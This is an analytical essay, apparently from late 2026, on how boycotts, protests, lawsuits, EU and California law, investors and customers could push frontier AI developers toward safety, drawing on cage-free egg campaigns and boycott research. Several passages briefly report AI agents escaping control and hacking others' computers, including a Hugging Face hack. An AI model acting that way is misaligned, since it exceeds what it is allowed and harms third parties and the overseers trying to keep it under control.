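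On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but no authority can enforce the accord. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

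The strongest argument for the accord is that it could make outside audits normal at most leading developers within months. Congress might later make them compulsory, as California did with safety frameworks. Anthropic also moved toward outside audits in October, when it agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

Thirteen days before the signing, 20 organisations had told the Senate why such an arrangement would not satisfy them. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they welcomed the companies' recent transparency promises as progress but objected that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The companies' patchy record on their 2023 promises to the White House supports this objection.

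*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months after the accord, sets out principles for a federal law. This would be surprising if the companies had signed the accord to avoid legislation. UA.News reports that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed independent bodies to test models, and a regulator that can ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. He says only a law can make every company comply, and he wants it mainly to set minimum requirements rather than maximum ones.

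Asking for a law is easy, though, when Congress is unlikely to pass one. The accord is more obviously useful to the president, who can now cite it when asked what he has done. He has also said he is open to more safeguards, Scripps News reported. The accord will look more like a first step if the auditors publicly criticize a company and it changes its plans.

### What outside campaigners did

The summer's incidents gave campaigners many new recruits. Sign-ups to PauseAI, which has groups in 17 countries, quadrupled after the news about runaway agents in August and September, according to the Croatian site Srednja.hr, citing the Guardian. The number of new volunteers doubled after the Hugging Face hack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Signing up takes a minute, so these figures don't measure how many people took further action.

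PauseAI seems to have grown because of the incidents and an insider's warning, so its growth probably didn't cause the first pauses. It could make later pauses harder to abandon if the new volunteers stay.

The protests themselves were small and had different aims:

- On 10 August more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has an office, and police arrested 13. QuitGPT and the climate group Sunrise Movement organised the protest, where students held signs reading "OpenAI bought my senator", as Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reported.
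- In mid-September dozens of people marched in San Francisco from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to city hall. They wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, the Romanian agency Mediafax reported.
- On 9 November police arrested five people who had blocked an employee entrance at Anthropic's Manhattan offices. They opposed the share sale because they feared that an AI crash could bring down the economy, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

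Only the San Francisco marchers were mainly asking for a pause. They urged the mayor to declare a local AI emergency, though a city has no obvious power to stop a company from training a model. Their appeal to employees to quit and press for international limits made more sense, since the companies have repeatedly given in to their own staff.

A British group called Pull the Plug, which began in January, prefers to disrupt events. Its members broke into a dinner at a London hotel where an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia was due to speak. The group has about 300 members, and an anonymous donor from the technology industry funds its work.

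The Senate letter came from a much broader alliance of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. Five people, including Alex Bores, also signed individually. The signatories wanted binding government safety standards, independent evaluations of advanced models before companies used them even internally, and a federal floor, but they did not ask for a pause.

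None of this had become law by early December. But Lori Trahan's outline of 19 November included a floor, and Amodei's principles of 30 November include many of the letter's demands. The letter may have helped, although the election and the incidents gave legislators stronger reasons to act.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. No single developer could meet that demand, because it would require governments, including China's, to agree on a halt and find a way to verify it.

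### The suit to stop new models

On 12 November four non-profits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, which Congress had not done. People could keep using the existing models.

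The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the same two doctrines that Attorney General Bonta used against OpenAI four days later. They name five practices that they consider unlawful, which Bot Mutiny lists from the complaint:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
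- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Some of these will be much easier to challenge in court than others. Unauthorised hacking is already illegal, and OpenAI has admitted that its agents did it. No statute forbids developing AGI, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that the attempt is itself an unfair practice or a nuisance. A judge may be reluctant to rule that way for a whole industry based on harm that hasn't happened yet.

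The non-profits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that such a diversion can qualify as a loss, in a case where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

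Unusually, much of the evidence in the case comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the complaint, argues that companies may not release products they know to be unsafe. The argument is powerful, but it could deprive the public of one of its few sources of information about the risks. If such statements can shut down a company's research, its lawyers will tell executives to stop making them.

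Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By the following day, none of the five had filed an answer in court, and no judge had ruled. OpenAI may partly repeat its response to Florida, when its spokesperson said that AI policy should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company", but that argument will be less useful against plaintiffs who have sued five companies at once.

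## What each route can cost a developer

A developer facing a boycott, a bill or a lawsuit will normally yield if it expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. Tyler Johnston, a former campaigner at the animal-welfare organisation The Humane League, made this point to AI safety advocates in August 2023. He did so in a comment on *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, 2023), a post that urged them to learn from animal-welfare campaigns against food companies.

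Johnston doubted that AI campaigns could meet the condition. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can work out the extra cost in advance. A frontier developer that accepts a serious safeguard may fall behind its rivals, and nobody can say how much it would lose. Harris replied that this competition could help campaigners, because a threat to slow a company down by even a few months would be powerful. Johnston said this made him less certain. He later founded The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53.

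Both costs are estimates, and a company discounts a threat it thinks is unlikely. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion justifies about $100 million in concessions. Johnston also pointed out that a company may worry about looking like an easy target if it gives in once.

### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

At the start of 2026, OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. By mid-August, its business revenue exceeded its consumer revenue, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report of what the company's finance chief told shareholders. OpenAI had not expected business revenue to match consumer revenue until the end of the year. A consumer boycott therefore threatened most of OpenAI's revenue when QuitGPT began in February, but less than half six months later.

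Anthropic depends on consumers much less. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned 79% of its revenue from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the company's prospectus. Companies buy subscriptions too, so these figures don't separate business revenue from consumer revenue. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80%.

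About 40 million smaller customers brought in 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, or roughly $230 each. Its five largest customers brought in about 25% over nine months. A consumer campaign would have to persuade nearly all of the 40 million to leave to cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing those five companies would.

### A boycott and a fine in dollars

If 2.5 million subscribers paying $20 a month left for a year, the developer would lose $600 million in revenue. This assumes that they would all otherwise have stayed, and it ignores what the developer would save by no longer serving them.

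That is 3% of $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and companies calculate it differently. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026).

The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which in this example would also be $600 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about what 4,200 subscribers pay in a year.

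Both companies have grown a lot since then. OpenAI's revenue for July to September was about $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and Anthropic's was about $17 billion. The last two columns below show these quarterly figures multiplied by four.

| | Run rate of $20 billion | OpenAI, at $40 billion | Anthropic, at $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
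| Loss if 2.5 million subscribers leave for a year | $600 million (3%) | $600 million (1.5%) | $600 million (0.9%) |
| Fine of 3% | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Departures that would cost as much as the fine | 2.5 million | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| Time the developer needs to take in $1 million | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |

Some reports give OpenAI a much higher run rate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) cites an estimate of almost $70 billion in late September, 70% more than at the start of the quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the quarterly revenue, because the starting rate would have been about $41 billion a year, which would bring in $10 billion in three months without any growth.

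The table probably exaggerates what the ChatGPT boycott cost OpenAI. The 2.5 million figure is QuitGPT's own total from March, which included people who only shared a post. QuitGPT separately estimated 200,000 cancellations, which would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.1% of its revenue at the current rate. OpenAI told investors it had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, so even 2.5 million cancellations would be a loss of one customer in forty.

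Investors kept financing OpenAI despite an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or nearly $120 million a day, although QuitGPT had expected the company's losses to make it vulnerable. Losing $600 million in revenue would add about five days' worth of such losses to the year.

This comparison understates what a boycott can cost, because a company pays a fine once but loses a customer's money for as long as the customer stays away. Investors may also take the departures as a sign of more losses to come. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors thought it had permanently lost $600 million in yearly revenue and kept the same multiple, its value would fall by about $13 billion, or less than 1%.

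### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its developer is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

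A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it must write a safety framework, give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, and usually have outside evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

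Signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody is hurt. That makes the code better suited than SB 53 to incidents like the Hugging Face hack, although it is unclear how far it applies to tests of unreleased models.

Companies and campaigners fought over these rules for years. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and groups including the Future of Life Institute campaigned to add them. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against treating such models as high-risk by default. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Negotiators kept the duties but let developers use a code to show that they comply.

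In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU AI Act. The European Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, and those duties took effect a month later.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines. Four months is too short to judge how it will use these powers. Under another digital law, the Commission fined X, Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

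The legal limit on a fine is a share of the previous financial year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can rise quickly for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. A fine in 2027 could reach $1 billion based on revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone.

### Losing a market or losing in court

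The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. Suppose a developer with $68 billion in revenue earns 15% of it in the EU (an invented share). Losing that market for a year would cost it about $10 billion, five times the largest possible fine.

Such a threat worked quickly in Italy in 2023. At the end of March, the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. These privacy concessions were easy to make, so they don't show that OpenAI would have delayed a model to keep the Italian market. In May, Altman said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

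American courts can impose large costs too. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Bonta is using against OpenAI, allows up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count a great many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation under this law and a related one.

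A private group can't collect these penalties, but it can ask a court for an order. If the four non-profits persuaded a judge to stop new models, the five companies would lose far more than they would from any fine in the table. A developer can treat a fine as a business expense and carry on, but if it defies a court order, it risks further penalties until it obeys.

Even disclosure duties can become expensive when others use the information. An attorney general can compare a company's safety framework with what the company did, and an incident report may lead to a lawsuit or legislative action.

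### What complying can cost

A developer that already tests its models can publish the results at little cost. Delaying a model costs much more, because business customers often switch to whichever model is best for a task. Sacra describes work moving between OpenAI and Anthropic as each releases a better model.

Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough upper estimate of what a delay could cost. Its run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, about $5 billion a month. If all of this growth depended on new models and a six-week delay pushed it back by six weeks, Anthropic would take in about $7 billion less over the following year. The actual loss would probably be much lower, since existing products also gain customers and Anthropic kept its releases on schedule during its training delay. But even a third of that amount would exceed the largest EU fine in the table.

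A fine of this size can therefore make a developer publish reports or pay for audits, but it may not make the developer stop training. Laws meant to stop a dangerous model must include the power to forbid its release.

Some safeguards also reduce sales directly. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers probably include other AI companies training models on Claude's answers. Cutting off all the customers who broke the rules would cost Anthropic about three times as much as losing 2.5 million subscribers.

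A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder still to accept. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic regards using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan and says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If Anthropic believes this, hardly any boycott could make it stop pursuing self-improvement.

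### Rivals who gain from a boycott

Most customers who leave one developer go to another, so a boycott moves business from the targeted company to its rivals, which may be no safer. A law applies to every developer within its scope, so none of them gains customers merely because another complied.

A rule that binds every developer changes the cost of complying as well as the cost of refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside audit costs $20 million and delays a model by two weeks, during which the developer loses $500 million of business to its rivals. The audit would cost a developer acting alone $520 million. If every developer had to wait for the same audit, each would keep most of its business and pay little more than $20 million. A boycott doesn't reduce the $520 million, and a company that has just lost customers may feel even less able to afford a delay.

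Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. His conclusion fits the argument but is overstated, since Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. Competition evidently leaves a developer some room to pause alone, though perhaps only for weeks.

One objection to relying on laws is that they stop at borders. The EU can regulate a Chinese model on sale in Europe, but it can't prevent a Chinese company from training one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are particularly hard to recall. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its powerful Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies already sell access to it. A boycott has the same weakness, because a person who gives up ChatGPT can switch to Kimi.

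A boycott can reward a safer company, and its rivals may then copy it. Anthropic advertises its caution and took in far more than OpenAI in the third quarter, so a company can have a reputation for safety and still succeed commercially. But PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its popular coding tool. A boycott rewards safety only if customers judge it correctly, and Claude gained users in the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Customers' money also helps the winning company develop more powerful models, and many campaigners want to slow that development down.

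### Shareholders and share offerings

Investors have more at stake than subscribers, but at several frontier developers they have little control. Google's founders hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. In 2024, shareholders voted on a resolution to have Meta report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. It won only about 17% of the votes, although a majority of shareholders other than Zuckerberg appear to have supported it.

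Anthropic gave its new shareholders even less power. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the company says its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that this majority is four of seven directors. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which gives staff another source of influence.

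This structure protects Anthropic from both investors who want faster releases and those who want more caution. At the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models' safety and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders have no practical way to enforce this promise if the founders change their minds.

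Selling shares to the public forces a company to disclose more, including bad news. Anthropic listed 88 risks in its prospectus, the first being that its models might act in ways nobody intended. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

These warnings did not deter investors. On 10 November Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later the four non-profits sued to stop its new models. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 the following week, and that trading opened at $111.50. Investors either thought the suit would fail or expected returns that justified the risk. Anthropic also had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale, so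 it could have survived a postponement.

OpenAI postponed its public share sale beyond 2026, saying it wanted to deal with safety concerns first. That suggests an incident can delay a company's access to public investors, although OpenAI was also losing far more money than Anthropic and may have had other reasons to wait.

### Insurers

An insurer can refuse to cover a risk or charge more for it, and an uninsured company has to pay for any damage itself. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions.

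In principle, insurers could require safety tests before they cover a developer, as they have long required sprinklers in buildings. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies do much less for safety, because they have no reason to check how careful the company is, though the developer then has more to lose in court. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance. Insurance also could not cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt both the developer and its insurer.

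### What large customers could demand

Large customers can probably put the most market pressure on a developer. Many of Anthropic's can cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch report, and five of them account for a quarter of its revenue. Animal-welfare campaigners have done well against catering companies for a similar reason, since a caterer can't easily do without a client like a hospital or a university.

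Cloud providers could also set conditions for the models they sell. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. But Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, so they have little reason to slow its growth.

So far, large customers have mostly reacted to things other than safety. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to disappointing models and to problems with how one of them retained customers' data. As a group, customers who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September, even after a summer of alarming incidents across the industry.

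In 2026, the Pentagon pressed a frontier developer harder than any other buyer did, demanding that Anthropic put fewer limits on Claude. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic took in over the first nine months of the year. Despite the government's retaliation, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third.

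## What earlier campaigns show about combining the two routes

Animal-welfare groups have pressed American food companies through both the market and the law for about twenty years. AI campaigners most often cite their campaign for cage-free eggs. In 2010, fewer than 5% of American laying hens lived outside cages, according to United Egg Producers' *Facts & Stats*.

Groups such as The Humane League usually began by privately asking a company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refused, they publicised undercover footage from farms and protested outside its premises until it published a pledge with a date. They mostly targeted companies that bought eggs, because a restaurant chain has a brand to protect and few shoppers could name an egg farmer. In September 2015 McDonald's promised to go cage-free in the United States and Canada by 2025. That gave farmers a reason to build cage-free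 barns, which made it easier for other companies to make the same promise. By the end of 2016 roughly 200 American companies had made cage-free pledges, including Walmart.

It was easy for companies to make cage-free pledges at first, since most gave themselves a full decade to meet them (The Humane League, 2026). The Humane League's campaign now names the companies that have missed their own deadlines. McDonald's finished switching to cage-free eggs in the US about two years early, but the grocer Kroger lowered its target to around 70% by 2030. Early estimates suggested that keeping every pledge would require about 70% of the national flock to be cage-free by 2026. The share in May 2026 was about 48%, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*, so the companies as a group are well behind, even with help from state laws.

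### What Proposition 12 added

In November 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12. Since January 2022, it has required eggs sold in the state to come from cage-free hens, wherever the farm is. A seller who breaks the law risks a $1,000 fine or up to 180 days in jail, and can't extend its own deadline by five years, as Kroger did. Pork producers challenged the law, which also covers pigs and calves, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Poultry Times (2026) lists ten states with cage-free laws.

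The timing suggests that the pledges mattered too. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* cites government estimates that the cage-free share rose from 12.9% in 2017 to 24% at the end of 2021, just before California's cage-free rule took effect. Some farmers were already preparing for that rule, so the pledges can't explain the whole increase. The share has roughly doubled since then, though published figures may count organic hens differently.

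Informa Markets also reports that state sales bans would cover nearly 25% of Americans by 2026. If people in those states eat as many eggs as everyone else, the bans account for at most about 25 of the 48 percentage points. The true figure is lower, because some of those people would have bought cage-free eggs anyway. The rest must come from pledges and ordinary demand for cage-free and organic eggs.

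Federal preemption now threatens California's egg rules as well as its AI laws. In July 2025 the Justice Department sued the state, arguing that federal law on egg inspection overrides its egg rules.

### Can AI campaigners copy this?

Harris argued in 2023 that AI developers might give in to small campaign groups, as food companies had over the treatment of animals. Those groups negotiated first and threatened bad publicity if the talks failed. They didn't need to convert most consumers to their view of animals or wait for a legislature to act.

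The comparison is weakest on cost. In 2015 the Coalition for a Sustainable Egg Supply, a research project backed by the food industry, found that eggs from cage-free barns cost about 36% more to produce. If eggs made up 5% of a restaurant's costs (an invented share), switching to cage-free eggs would raise its total costs by less than 2%. As Johnston pointed out, a developer can't calculate the cost of stopping a model's training in this way.

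McDonald's could buy eggs from many farms. In 2021, 627 American operations had at least 50,000 hens, according to the Iowa Egg Council. A bank that wants a powerful AI model from a more careful developer has only a few to choose from, and the most careful one may not sell the model the bank needs. But AI campaigners have far fewer companies to persuade. Five or six pledges, if kept, would cover most frontier AI development in the United States.

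Keeping track of hens is also much easier than judging a model's safety. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the cage-free flock at about 149 million hens at the start of July. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) reported 312 million hens laying table eggs, which confirms the 48% cage-free share. An inspector can see whether a barn has cages but not whether a model will behave well outside its tests, and the experts who run those tests disagree about what the results mean.

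Harris's argument therefore works best for demands like the egg pledge, such as publishing a safety report before every release. It works badly for a long pause, because one company's refusal can lead the others to break their commitments.

### When boycotted companies give way

Egg campaigns may have been unusually successful, so studies of many boycotts are a better guide to the odds of success. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, analysed boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About 28% of the targets conceded. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention, and that attention had a larger effect if the company's reputation had already declined.

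That 28% figure covers only boycotts that reached a national newspaper, so it doesn't represent boycotts in general. The research also counts a company as having conceded if it publicly said it would do what the boycotters wanted, even if it later broke that promise.

Lost sales seem to matter less than boycotters expect. In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that the typical boycott doesn't much affect revenue and that media attention matters more than petition signatures. He studied 133 boycotts and found, according to the Kellogg School of Management, that targets' share prices fell by an average of half a percent after the boycott was announced. If the boycott continued, they fell by another 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

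### What a boycott does to political influence

A boycott can also affect the regulatory route by making politicians wary of the company. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) matched each of 203 cases of boycotted firms from 1990 to 2007 with an unboycotted firm of similar size and standing in the same industry. It compared how the two groups' campaign donations changed between the quarter before the boycott and the quarter after.

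The share of donations that politicians returned rose by about 1.6 percentage points at the boycotted firms relative to the others, a small increase that roughly doubled the usual share. The effect came from boycotts that newspapers covered more than once, but 70% of boycotts got only a single article. Companies that gave in had, if anything, more donations returned, perhaps because a concession confirms that the complaint was fair.

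The published version, *Blacklisted Businesses* (McDonnell and Werner, 2016), found that boycotted firms also received fewer invitations to testify in Congress and fewer government contracts. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that the lost contracts were worth about $167 million in one quarter. She also said that it was mainly Democrats who returned donations, as they have more to fear from being associated with an unpopular company.

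The companies adapted, however. In an interview with Brooks in *Q&A*, Werner described later work with McDonnell in which boycotted firms turned to lobbying, which they had to disclose in much less detail. Their chief executives also gave more of their own money, as did relatives with the same surname and address. A boycott can therefore make a company's influence harder to see without reducing it much.

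### When the threat of a law changes a company

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies cut pollution before any law requires it because campaigning for a law is expensive, and an industry can prevent a campaign by voluntarily giving the public part of what it wants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and would cost campaigners $60 million to pass. Passing it would produce a net gain of $40 million. But if the industry first provides half the benefit voluntarily, the law would add only $50 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The campaign never starts, and the industry avoids the strict law. The public gains $50 million, which is more than it would have gained from the campaign, but it loses out if the companies drop their voluntary measures once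 the danger of a law has passed.

Maxwell and his colleagues tested part of this theory using factories' releases of toxic chemicals in American states from 1988 to 1992. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely stricter rules were, and found that releases fell more where membership was higher. This supports the theory but isn't conclusive, because states with many conservationists may also have had more customers and employees who cared about pollution.

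In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad add boycotts to a model of this kind. If there is no regulator, activists boycott to get the company to regulate itself. If there is one, the company regulates itself to avoid government regulation, and activists boycott to make a law more likely. A boycott can therefore succeed even if the company changes nothing, provided it helps a law pass afterwards.

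### When voluntary action weakens support for a law

People in the invented example stop campaigning because of a calculation, but real people might lose interest because a voluntary scheme sounds reassuring. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials were told about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

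Their result concerns stated support, which may recover when a programme disappoints. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, raise the possibility that support for a law instead grows after companies adopt a practice. Cage-free eggs are one of their examples, and California shows at least that a wave of company pledges needn't stop a law. Voters there passed Proposition 12 by a wide margin two years after the wave, when many of the largest buyers had already said the change was possible.

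### Radical and moderate campaigners

Movements also divide the work between groups that disrupt and groups that negotiate. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. The moderate group won more support when the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Support for the moderate group did not increase when the radical group had a radical aim but used ordinary tactics.

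The researchers measured support for the moderate group, which isn't the same as support for the movement or for a law. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that used them. A radical group may therefore help its moderate allies while making their shared cause less popular.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

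*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject than these studies, none of which is about AI. Pi and colleagues found 87 candidate cases by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from two earlier studies and the press. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when new cases no longer added to their categories. Three researchers coded the cases and settled disagreements over 12 of them.

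They found five factors that repeatedly affected the outcome:

- whether the harm was tangible and people could trace it to someone;
- whether those affected formed a visible coalition;
- what giving way would cost the organisation, and whether it had an alternative;
- whether an authority could enforce the demand;
- how the campaigners framed the problem.

Strength in one factor didn't make up for the lack of another. Campaigners had good evidence of harm against both Anthropic and Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but only the writers who sued Anthropic had a court that could make the company pay. In 2025, after a federal judge ruled against it over pirated books it had used for training, Anthropic agreed to settle the suit for at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated copies. European authorities fined Clearview €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024, but it has largely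 avoided paying because it has no European base.

Visible coalitions failed when the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened something central to the organisation. Pi and colleagues cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause as an example. Thousands signed it, but nobody could point to a victim of the models it wanted to prevent, and the companies would have had to stop their main work. Pi and colleagues also report that Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic had no real effect.

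Employee protests against Google's military work have had different results. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Since 2021 hundreds of workers at Google and Amazon have protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. That contract bars the companies from ending the service in response to a boycott, and both still hold it.

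We can't use the study to estimate how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases for variety and could find only disputes that had become public. Most of the cases concern welfare systems, policing, chatbots and copyright rather than dangerous frontier models. But the study's account fits what happened soon after publication. The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 had a victim and an identifiable culprit, and OpenAI could fix its test environment without giving up its business. OpenAI paused some training within weeks. The 2023 letter had asked for a longer pause before any comparable incident.

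### How one route helps the other

A credible legal threat can produce changes before anyone carries it out. OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit in control is consistent with this, since two attorneys general could have taken the company to court. Maxwell and his colleagues' finding probably applies well to officials who already have such powers, but less well to a bill in Congress, which a developer may reasonably expect to fail.

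Voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass, because legislators can see that companies are able to comply. SB 53 is a close example, since it made the safety frameworks that leading developers already had a legal requirement. The egg campaigns suggest that this effect also occurs outside AI, but it helps only with measures that some companies have already tried.

A law can also stop companies from abandoning their promises. Without one, Anthropic was able to withdraw its promise to pause. But Proposition 12 is a precedent only for laws that set the standard themselves. It specified how farmers must house their hens, whereas SB 53 lets each AI developer write its own framework.

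Boycotts might make AI developers lose political allies, as McDonnell and Werner found with other companies. The ChatGPT boycott is so far a counterexample, since the Pentagon amended OpenAI's contract and kept the company as a supplier. McDonnell and Werner's results probably apply only weakly here, because a government can replace most contractors more easily than it can replace a frontier developer. Their data also end in 2007, before super PACs existed. Super PACs support candidates by buying advertisements, which candidates can't return as they can donations.

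Radical protest could make moderate demands look more reasonable, but there is little evidence of this in AI campaigns. Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate five weeks after students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington building, but nothing shows that the occupation helped them. If the experiments are right, PauseAI's lawful marches wouldn't produce the effect, because it depends on radical methods and PauseAI is radical only in its aim.

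### How one route gets in the other's way

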